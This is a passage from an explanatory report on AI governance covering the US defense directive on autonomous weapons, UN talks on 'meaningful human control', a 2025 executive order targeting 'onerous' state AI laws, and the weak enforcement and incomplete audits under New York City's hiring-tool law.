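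| Before use in the field | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | The weapon worked in realistic tests. Operators have training, procedures and controls they can readily understand. Lawyers have reviewed it again. |

Engineers can design and test for these requirements. A drone that searches for enemy radars needs a time limit and a boundary, and testers can check whether it turns back when it reaches either one. But the directive doesn't specify how large the area can be or how long the search can last. Officials could approve a drone that hunts over ten square kilometers for an hour, or one that hunts over a thousand for a day, and call the human judgment "appropriate" in both cases.

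Some weapons are exempt from the review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships from sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of it, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The department doesn't publish its reviews and can rewrite the directive, and nobody outside the department can sue to enforce it. Congress has asked for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029. The directive therefore has some force inside the department, but the public can't tell how much.

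#### "Meaningful human control" at the United Nations

In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Supporters wanted a treaty that would ban weapons without such control. The United States has resisted the word "control" because it could suggest that a person must steer or approve each attack.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on principles that make people responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but the principles aren't binding. More recent drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording includes both "judgement" and "control", the terms preferred by the two sides, and each government can still decide what "context-appropriate" means.

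In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons in New York, where a single government can't block a decision. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The group of experts in Geneva had until 2026 to propose elements of an agreement, in time for a conference that November of the members of the treaty it works under. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force by early December.

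Campaigners have offered fairly specific versions of "meaningful human control", such as limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, so the wording isn't the main obstacle. Military powers that want to avoid commitments can reject a precise text as easily as a vague one, and probably have more reason to.

### Which state laws are "onerous"?

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation*, the order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws that conflict with that policy, and laws the Justice Department should consider challenging in court.

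The order didn't define "onerous". At a minimum, the evaluation had to cover laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the order gave Colorado's 2024 law as an example, but that it was unclear whether the list would include newer laws, such as California's on companion chatbots. A state legislator couldn't tell whether requiring a three-hour reminder for children was onerous.

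The word mattered because states on the list could lose part of their share of a $42 billion federal program for broadband internet. Without a list, that condition could not be applied to any state.

The evaluation was due on March 11, 2026. Six days earlier, S&P Global still expected it on time in *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), but the Commerce Department missed the deadline. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a review of US AI policy through May, describes the order and the many state laws passed since, but does not mention a published list.

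Other parts of the administration did more. The Justice Department set up its task force in January and joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April. In March the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law that would override state AI laws imposing "undue" burdens, a term no clearer than "onerous".

The Justice Department didn't need the list to sue. As LawAI explains, the order told the task force to challenge state laws on grounds such as conflict with federal regulations or with the Constitution's limits on state interference in interstate commerce. A judge would decide whether a state law was unconstitutional or overridden by federal law, and calling the law onerous wouldn't settle either question.

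The order may still have influenced legislators who feared a lawsuit or the loss of funds. Colorado repealed the only law the order named, but its legislators had been trying to change that law since before Trump signed the order. Other states were not obviously deterred. Georgia, Idaho and Iowa, all with Republican governors, passed chatbot laws in 2026, and Illinois passed its frontier law that summer.

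### Can a duty work without enforcement?

A company may follow an unenforced law because its lawyers are cautious, its customers ask about compliance, or it expects a stricter regulator later. Training staff or auditing software also takes time, so a company that waits until it is fined may be fined again before it can comply.

New York City provides the best evidence. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports, and they knew of no enforcement action by the city. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs because of the law. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

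Some employers even published results that could hurt them. In the larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The students' 2023 sample had suggested that employers were hiding bad ratios, because only nine of its 386 were below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one audit can contain many ratios, but the larger collection makes it hard to argue that employers published only flattering audits.

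The effect was small, though, and may have been fading. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, while more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all of that software ranks people, so the share of companies that should have published an audit is unknown. The law requires an audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

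Many of the published audits were also incomplete. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and leaving those people out can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and another 50 applicants gave no sex. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from

40 / 150 = 27% to (40 + 50) / 150 = 60%

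so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, instead of the reported 0.8. It's unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group, but even under milder assumptions Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the published ratios could fall below 0.8.

Some auditors used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit gives the employer a document to publish but can't show whether the tool treats anyone unfairly.
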